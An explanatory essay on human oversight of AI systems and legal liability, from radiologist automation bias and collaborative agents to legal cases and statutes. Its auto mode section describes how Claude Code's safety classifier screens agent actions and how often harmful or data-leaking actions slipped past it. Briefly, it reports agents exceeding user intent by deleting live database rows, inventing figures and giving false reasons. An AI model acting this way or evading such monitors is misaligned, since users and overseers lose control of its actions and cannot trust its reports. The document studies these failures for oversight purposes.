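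The pattern may extend beyond scans. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 Americans read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a cancer drug. When the AI advised the standard dose, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it advised an unusual dose, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice. This also suggests that agreeing with the AI is safer for doctors, although participants were again judging a written case, and did so in March 2020, when fewer people had experience of AI.

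It is less clear whether real reviewers respond to the incentive. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of them. But this fear might make reviewers work more carefully instead of copying the AI.

The most direct evidence comes from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small experiment on chest X-rays. In four cases with a real abnormality, the researchers made the AI wrongly report a normal result. Radiologists missed the abnormality 2.7% of the time without AI, 33.0% when told the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and 26.7% when told it would be deleted.

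Deleting the AI's result removed about 6 of the 30 percentage points of the effect, so fear of the record was probably not the main reason radiologists agreed with the AI. The rest looks more like ordinary automation bias, since radiologists followed the AI even when nobody could later compare their answer with it. The 6-point difference is in the direction Baird's argument predicts, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily. This difference also concerns missed diagnoses, where the mock-juror results suggest that agreeing with the AI offers little legal protection, though radiologists may not know that.

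Radiologists report little deference to AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds. Only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed. These self-reports are weak evidence, because the clinicians in the knee-scan study also believed the AI hadn't misled them. A radiologist can also distrust an alarm and still order another scan to be safe.

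Fear of blame may therefore plausibly lead doctors to agree with AI too often, but it probably matters less than automation bias, at least for missed diagnoses. No comparable experiment has measured how fear of blame affects unnecessary follow-up, where the incentive to agree with the AI should be strongest.

Radiologists are better protected if they record their own reading before seeing the AI's result and if courts hear the AI's error rates. These two remedies could also make it easier to overrule a doubtful alarm by reducing the legal risk. Deleting the AI's result might reduce radiologists' fear of liability too, but an injured patient would then lose the evidence that the AI had found the problem.

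## Agents that work together with a person

A radiologist or loan officer usually sees a finished result and decides whether to accept it. A person working with a collaborative agent has more chances to prevent a mistake but spends more time on the task, and it can be harder to work out afterwards whose mistake it was.

### One task from plan to acceptance

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and edit files. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work for the next day.

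1. **Planning.** If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then lists the steps in plain language. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up point and presses "Accept". Nothing runs before that.
2. **Execution.** The agent works in a browser that the employee can see. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one, which also needs the employee's approval.
3. **Questions.** The agent's instructions tell it to try everything else before asking for help. It also needs approval for actions that can't be undone. The developers marked some types of action as always irreversible (uploading a file) and others as never irreversible (scrolling). For unclear types, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.
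4. **Correction.** The employee can pause the agent, pick a different seat in the same browser and hand control back.
5. **Acceptance.** The employee checks the booking against the record of the agent's actions. A follow-up request that needs more work starts a new plan.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, reading files and some programming. A language model played the user. It was either a stronger model than the agent's own or the same model with a human-written plan for solving each question.

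| Set-up | Questions solved | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| With a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had the human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

These help rates understate how much the simulated user did. It also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer if the agent didn't produce one, which happened on 18% of questions in the most successful set-up. It sometimes gave away the answer by accident, too.

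The tests date from April and May 2025 and used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than today's models. The gain from help has probably shrunk since then, because an agent that solves 90% of questions alone can gain at most 10 percentage points.

Twelve real users also tried the system, running three tasks at once. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences, and users mainly complained that the system was slow. Taking part in the work doesn't necessarily stop people from accepting a doubtful result. One user noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website to look up ticket prices, but decided to trust the answer anyway.

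### How often to stop and check

Many agents ask the user to check only the finished result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents this way. When a result was wrong, the users typically went back through the steps to find the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the later steps.

Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of this pattern to choose where the agent should stop for a check. In a test with 48 people, checks at these points cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The test didn't include approval of every step.

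A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how the best number of checks depends on the agent. Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each. A check takes two minutes and finds any mistake, and the agent then redoes everything since the last check. If *p* is the chance of a mistake at each step and the user checks after every *k* steps, the average time in minutes is

(20 / k) × (k + 2) / (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

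| When the user checks | Average time, 5% chance of a mistake per step | Average time, 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 61 minutes | 24 minutes |
| After every five steps | 36 minutes | 29 minutes |
| After every step | 63 minutes | 60 minutes |

With the less reliable agent, checking every five steps is much faster than checking every step or only at the end, but with the more reliable one, a single check at the end is fastest. So as agents improve, checks along the way become harder to justify as a way to save time. But the calculation assumes the agent can redo its work. It can't take back a payment or an email, so a person has to check those before they are sent.

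### Approving plans and approving single steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which may mean that they read plans but approve permission requests without reading them. A plan describes the whole task in plain language before the work starts, when it is still easy to change, whereas a permission request interrupts the work.

Interviews with developers support this explanation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put a lot of work into drafting plans with the agent and splitting tasks into pieces they could test separately, but they rarely watched it work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrated on planning. Some had several agents work on a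 plan and used the agents' disagreements to find its weak points.

But the rejection rates don't measure how well people catch mistakes, since most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes. Someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different approach. And a task may have one plan but dozens of permission requests. If a user had a 3% chance of rejecting each request, independently of the others, they would reject at least one of 16 requests about 39% of the time. Users may therefore intervene in as many tasks through permission requests as through plans. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to plant similar mistakes in plans and permission requests.

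Approving a plan also helps only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. Yet some of them had seen agents go off on tangents, or forget a technical decision hours after making it. A user can reasonably approve a plan to "delete the old test files" without knowing that the agent will delete files from the wrong folder.

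Setting permissions in advance can weaken protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or blocked each action as it came up. Others first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

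The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved many of the unwanted actions. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

Plans may work better than Yan's rules did, because a plan covers one task, while a standing rule covers every future action of one kind. Unwanted actions were far more common in the experiment than they would be in normal use. This may be why the people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

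*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people modify a proposed action among the alternatives to approving every action. Combining these makes sense because they catch different mistakes. Plan review can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task, and requiring approval before an irreversible action can stop it from carrying out a good plan badly.

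### Speed and quality

Few studies have compared working with an agent to handing the same agent the whole task. The largest field experiments instead compare people who have an agent with people who don't.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in August 2024. Some workers, chosen at random, supervised an agent that handled standard enquiries, stepping in when necessary. They still handled all other chats themselves. The rest had no agent.

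Chats that were suitable for the agent were 16.8% shorter among workers who had it, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The workers' other chats became slightly shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, probably because workers could give those customers more attention. Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2% and ratings didn't clearly change. The length of a chat isn't the same as the time a worker spent on it, because workers handled about three chats at once.

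The researchers also matched the chats that the agent started with similar chats that people handled alone:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Worker decided to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software passed on a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
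| Software passed on an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

All the time saved came from chats that the agent finished alone. When a person had to step in, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Stepping in early seems to work better. The software usually handed over upset customers late in the chat, and the workers who took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. But the researchers didn't assign chats to these four groups at random, and customers who get upset may be harder to satisfy whoever helps them. Today's agents would also probably need a person to step in less often than this 2024 agent did.

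Working with an agent can also change the kind of work people produce. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each, with better text but worse images, and their ads were more alike. When the researchers ran the ads on the social network X, those from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

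The 50% gain is per person. A human pair has two workers, so it would still make about a third more ads in total than one person with an agent. The experiment didn't test agents working alone, so it can't show whether the person improved on what the agent would have made.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing collaboration with handing over a whole task. The researchers recorded 48 people doing office tasks such as data analysis and design, with any tools they liked. Those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair its work. This is weak evidence because only about 12 of the 48 used AI at all, and about three of those handed over the whole task. Participants also chose how to use AI, so those who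 handed over everything may have been less skilled.

The study also ran agents without human help. They were about 88% faster than people but far less accurate, and one invented figures when it couldn't read scanned bills. In one data analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for its files. After a person found them, the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a single example of a person doing only the step the agent couldn't do.

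Expertise seems to affect how people divide work with an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data science assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could check the agent's work.

Experienced people may also misjudge whether AI saves them time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools on software they knew well, although they had predicted they would be 20 to 24% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about today's agents.

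### Explaining a decision and attributing it

Chiodo and colleagues consider the trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it unavoidable. The trade-off comes from the back-and-forth between the person and the system. Suppose an agent helping a loan officer assess an application asks whether the applicant's postcode is relevant. The question reveals that the postcode might affect the result. Ten such questions would reveal more of how the decision is made, but the steps between them would remain opaque.

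But the officer's answer changes the agent's next question, which changes how the officer sees the application and answers later questions. If the bank then wrongly refuses the loan, it may be impossible to tell which exchange led to the mistake. If the officer had only approved a finished recommendation, it would be clear what the officer did, but much less clear how the agent reached its recommendation.

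Chiodo and colleagues accept that a log can record every question and answer, but doubt that it can show how much each answer mattered. To show this, an investigator would need to know what would have happened if the officer had answered differently.

Logs can sometimes help with that too. As with the dosing software, an investigator can rerun the agent, this time 100 times with the disputed answer changed. If the agent recommends the loan in 90 of those runs, but in only five with the original answer, the answer clearly mattered. However, the changed answer may lead the agent to ask new questions, and the investigator would have to guess how the officer would have answered them. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Logs therefore work best for short exchanges and for answers given near the end.

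Agreeing on roles in advance can avoid part of the problem. A bank could make the officer responsible for facts about the applicant and the agent's provider responsible for calculations. If a wrong income figure led to the refusal, the officer would be responsible, even if nobody could measure the figure's exact influence. This arrangement fails when a mistake involves both roles, for example if the agent asks a misleading question and the officer answers it accurately. Like an indemnity, it doesn't limit whom the applicant can sue.

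A long record of questions and reasons can look like an explanation of what an agent did even when the reasons are wrong. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents sometimes give confident but incorrect reasons for their actions.

The trade-off seems real for causation, but it can be avoided for responsibility. The law can decide who is responsible without measuring each party's influence, as it already does with vicarious liability. Unclear attribution causes more trouble when companies divide the cost between them, or when a prosecutor or professional regulator wants to punish one person.

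### Dividing liability as in the asbestos cases

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow from English asbestos cases when nobody can tell which of several possible causes led to the harm. Even a small exposure to asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Many victims had worked for several employers who carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused the disease. Under the ordinary rules of proof, the victims would have lost against every employer.

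In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed victims to claim from any employer that had materially increased their risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it decided that each employer owed only its share of the damages, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure would pay 30%.

Parliament changed this for mesothelioma within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim can claim the full amount from one responsible employer, which can seek contributions from the others. Proportional liability still applies to some other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case, the Court of Appeal limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk.

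Under the proposal, a court could hold liable anyone who materially increased the risk that a person and an AI system would fail together, such as a hospital that overworked its reviewers or a provider that trained its model on badly biased data. Suppose a court values a patient's injury at £300,000 and attributes 60% of the risk to the provider and 40% to the hospital. If the provider is bankrupt, the patient gets £120,000 from the hospital under the *Barker* rule. Under a rule like the one in the Compensation Act, the hospital would owe the full £300,000.

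The proposal would help victims who can't prove causation and give every company involved a reason to reduce the risk. It would also make it harder to put all the blame on the reviewer. But asbestos exposure is much easier to measure, since a court can count the years someone worked at each site. Nobody has a similar measure for how much a confusing screen or a tired reviewer adds to the risk.

English courts have also kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby's blindness could have come from too much oxygen or from several unrelated conditions, and the House of Lords required proof that the oxygen had caused it. It left that decision standing in *Fairchild*. A tired reviewer and a biased model are different kinds of risk, so a judge might well follow *Wilsher*. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that academics have criticised the asbestos decisions for resting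 on public policy instead of legal principle. That makes the idea better suited to legislation than to a court ruling.

### Lawyers who sign for AI-written text

Courts take the opposite approach with lawyers, who are responsible for what they sign however they produced it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every document filed with the court. By filing it, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Even if the lawyer exchanged 50 messages with a chatbot while writing it, the court doesn't need to work out which message led to an invented case.

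In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and a colleague signed the resulting document without checking the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the judge fined the lawyer who drafted the document $3,000 and two others who signed it $1,000 each.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by a few a day, so the total is probably well over 1,000 now. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Fines for lawyers in US courts are often between $1,000 and $10,000, but some judges consider fines too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. In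 England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite invented cases risk proceedings for contempt of court.

The growing number of cases shows that the rule doesn't reliably prevent mistakes, although lawyers' use of AI has grown too. The rule is still fairer than most that make one person responsible, because a lawyer can look up a case without knowing how the chatbot works. Applying the same rule to a doctor who can't see the patient's test results when approving a drug dose would create a moral crumple zone, because the doctor has no similar way to check the dose.

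Following the rule takes lawyers time. If a document cites 30 cases, confirming that each one exists might take a minute per case, or half an hour in total. Reading enough of each case to confirm that it supports the argument might take ten minutes per case, or five hours. At $300 an hour, the quick check costs $150 and the full check costs $1,500. If a $5,000 fine were the only risk, the quick check would pay for itself by removing a 3% chance of being fined, and the full check by removing a 30% chance. Lawyers have stronger reasons to do the full check, since they could also lose the case, the client or their licence. They already had to read the cases they cited before AI existed, so much of this work isn't new. But if a chatbot saves eight hours of research and writing, the full check reduces that saving to three hours.

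## Agents that act without approval at each step

A lawyer can check 30 citations in an afternoon, but an agent running overnight may take thousands of actions. Suppose an agent can act every five seconds, and a person needs ten seconds to read and approve each action. An hour of the agent's work then takes three hours, even if the person never looks away. A company with ten such agents would need about seven people just to approve actions, and tired reviewers soon approve almost everything.

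Groups of agents are even harder to supervise this way. An agent can split a task among subagents, which may split it again. A person who sees a request from the third layer may not know whether it serves anything the user wanted. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, on tasks that pass through thousands of subagents. Nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards.

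### From approving to monitoring

Many users stop approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive sessions with Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand (in the loop) and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

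That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they had wanted from the start. The figures also cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone in that group who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, so the comparison is partly between heavy users and everyone else.

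More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, which is a real query in Chiodo and colleagues' sense, and in only 11% did it ask for approval or confirmation. But an agent that doesn't realise it has misunderstood the task won't ask, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

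Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. A language model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower.

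Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and should ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The evidence on fatigue supports the case against requiring approval of every action. The proposed alternative is harder to turn into a rule, because people can be more or less able to intervene.

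### What takes the place of approval

**Limits on permissions** work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that can read a company's bank statements but has no access to payments can't pay the wrong supplier. The drawback is that someone has to configure each new ability, and many users don't bother. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

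**Automatic checks** examine an action just before it happens, as a human approver would, but much faster. They can let routine actions through and block the rest or send them to a person.

**Monitoring** means watching what agents do while they work. A program can follow hundreds of agents at once and alert a person to something unusual, such as several subagents opening the same customer's records. A person who has to watch continuously may stop paying attention, as Uber's test driver did in Tempe.

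Stop controls limit damage only once someone has noticed a problem, so they are much more useful when the agent also has a speed limit. Suppose an agent sends customers a wrong invoice every two seconds, and an employee notices after five minutes. By then, 150 customers have received one. If the agent could send only 20 messages an hour, no more than 20 would have.

**A later audit** can't prevent the first error, but it can reveal repeated ones. For a group of agents, the log has to link each action to the agent that took it and the request that led to it. Otherwise, an auditor could see that a file had disappeared but couldn't tell whether the user had asked for its deletion or which agent had misunderstood the request.

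For high-risk or irreversible actions, the AWS guidance still has the agent wait for a person.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented example of an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because the user can review and undo those edits. A classifier checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

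The classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If this first decision is to block, it reviews the action again with more careful reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to allow a bad action. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier checks the task when it is assigned and the subagent's actions when the results come back.

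The second look makes the check less annoying but also less safe:

| | First decision only | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted that got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the classifier. It reports that in tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

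In most of the real misses that the developers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know better than a classifier what they meant, which is a good reason to ask them when their instructions are ambiguous. But asking only helps if they read the question, and the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly approved commands that nobody could have wanted.

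After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if it cannot reach a person. False alarms alone could reach the 20-block limit in a long session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach it after 5,000 actions on average, or about seven hours at one action every five seconds. A company that leaves agents running overnight still needs to decide who will respond when they need approval.

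Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. For someone who actually reads every command, auto mode could be less safe.

### Auto mode in real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 out of 10. In this sample, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

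These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who work on important live systems, where mistakes would do more harm in either mode, may prefer manual approval. Accounts that share their data may also differ from those that don't.

Looking only at flagged sessions could also bias the comparison. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions but 400 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more that looks suspicious, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.5%. These rates nearly match the published figures, even though neither mode is safer in this example. The bias could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or grade a random sample of all sessions.

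The productivity figure has a similar weakness. At businesses that had adopted auto mode, developers who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't. But productive developers may be quicker to try new features, or may have more tasks that suit an unattended agent. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. If coworkers have to review every change, some of the waiting moves from the agent's user to the reviewers, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

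An experiment could settle much of this. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. If it had switched a random half of accounts a month earlier, it could have compared harm and output between the two groups, regardless of which mode people then chose. Until someone runs such a test, the planted-command experiment is better evidence that the classifier catches more than people do.

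### When a chatbot or a search engine gets it wrong

If nobody approves an AI's action, the company has no reviewer to blame. Companies have instead argued that the AI acted for itself, and that the person who relied on it should have checked.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal over incorrect information from the airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. A page linked in the same answer gave the correct rule, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused the refund.

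Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

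To hold Air Canada liable for negligence, Rivers had to find that it hadn't taken reasonable care. The airline supplied no information about the chatbot, so he made that finding without hearing how it worked or how the airline had tested it. This made the customer's case much easier. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is straightforward and would suit many similar disputes.

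The defence that users can check AI output for themselves failed again on 28 May 2026, when the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop showing false claims about a publishing company and its subsidiary. Google's AI-written search summary had linked them to dubious business practices and subscription traps, apparently because it had mixed them up with other firms. One of the pages it cited didn't mention them at all.

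Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. They added that a summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

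The ruling was an interim injunction, so Google didn't have to pay damages, though it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal. The judges left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. They didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained and a similar text was still appearing eight days later.

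In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) cites decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees German courts converging on holding the operator liable. But a Berlin court ruled the other way on 1 June, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It held that users understand AI search results as summaries of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not a company's reputation, so the two rulings can coexist for now. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle part of the question, since the Hamm court has allowed an appeal.

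It was never realistic for people to approve each of Google's AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of that number would be far too many for people to check. Schneier argues that companies should be liable for AI agents as they are for human ones, because otherwise they could escape liability by replacing a writer or doctor with software.

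### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The ban covers the whole supply chain, so neither the provider nor the deployer can use this defense against a victim.

The law rules out the defense that an agent acted on its own, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If an agent that tidies a customer's online storage deletes ten years of family photos, the company can still argue that the deletion wasn't foreseeable, that something else caused it, or that the customer was partly to blame for a careless instruction.

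A company may be able to recover part of the excluded defence by arguing that the deletion was unforeseeable, rather than that its agent acted autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, which makes ordinary liability rules hard to apply. The result will probably depend on how broadly courts describe the risk. It is easy to predict that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones, even if few people could predict the loss of a particular folder.

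Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes looking at how the person and the agent interacted, and separates cases in which the agent was merely a tool, the two planned together, or the agent drifted from what the person wanted. Ordinary product liability would still govern the tool cases. The drift cases are the hard ones because the user didn't choose the harmful course of action and the developer didn't specifically foresee it.

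The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt, whose loss was purely financial, or the Munich publishers.

### Diagnosis without a doctor

In two fields, companies or legislators have decided in advance who is accountable for what an autonomous system does. One is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes.

In 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, Digital Diagnostics' LumineticsCore, then sold as IDx-DR. A clinic employee photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist or repeat the test in a year. No doctor interprets the images. In the main trial, with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The FDA has since cleared competing products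 such as EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association recommends that developers of autonomous AI do this, because they are in the best position to manage the risk. Accepting liability also makes the product easier to sell, since a family doctor who can't read retinal images would have little reason to buy a tool that made them liable for its readings. The doctor still has to use the software on suitable patients and make sure that those with a positive result see a specialist.

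Software that detects 87% of cases will miss about 26 of every 200 patients who have the disease, and the company's promise doesn't guarantee them all compensation. A missed patient would normally still have to show that something had gone wrong beyond the known error rate and that earlier treatment would have helped, but they would know which company to pursue and that it had insurance.

A randomised trial by the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and co-authors, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2023, also measured how much clinics gain. They assigned 105 working days at an eye clinic in Bangladesh to run with or without the software, and 993 diabetes patients took part. On days with the software, patients with a negative result could finish their visit without seeing a specialist. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on those days, 40% more than the 1.14 they completed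 on the others.

The gain comes from spending less human time on easy cases, as in the Swedish mammography trial, but in the diabetes trial patients with a negative result had no human reader. The diabetes trial measured completed visits, not how many patients kept their sight. A clinic with a shorter queue of diabetes patients would gain less.

### The person in the driving seat

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", with an offence that arises from the way the car drives while it is driving itself, such as speeding or careless driving. This protection applies only in cars that regulators have authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally, to a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

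An authorised company is responsible for the driving instead. Regulators can fine it, require changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The company also commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information, which matters given the disputes over Tesla's crash data.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist while the user-in-charge is answering emails. The prosecutor has no case against the user for careless driving. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the cyclist can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anybody was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the cyclist doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

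The car can ask the user to take over, but must give them enough time to do so. Once that time runs out, the protection ends and the user has a driver's responsibilities again. The user therefore has to stay awake and fit to drive. They also remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts throughout. The handover could create a new crumple zone. If a car asks for help in heavy traffic and the user hesitates, investigators will have to decide whether the warning was long and clear enough, and much of the evidence will come from the company's own sensors.

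Motorists can't rely on this protection yet. The government plans pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Until a car is authorised, the person at the wheel is legally the driver, regardless of what the car can do.

### Singapore's framework and Harvard's dogs

Both of these schemes cover one narrow task. An office agent may handle tasks as different as booking flights and editing contracts, so it is much harder to test and authorise in advance.

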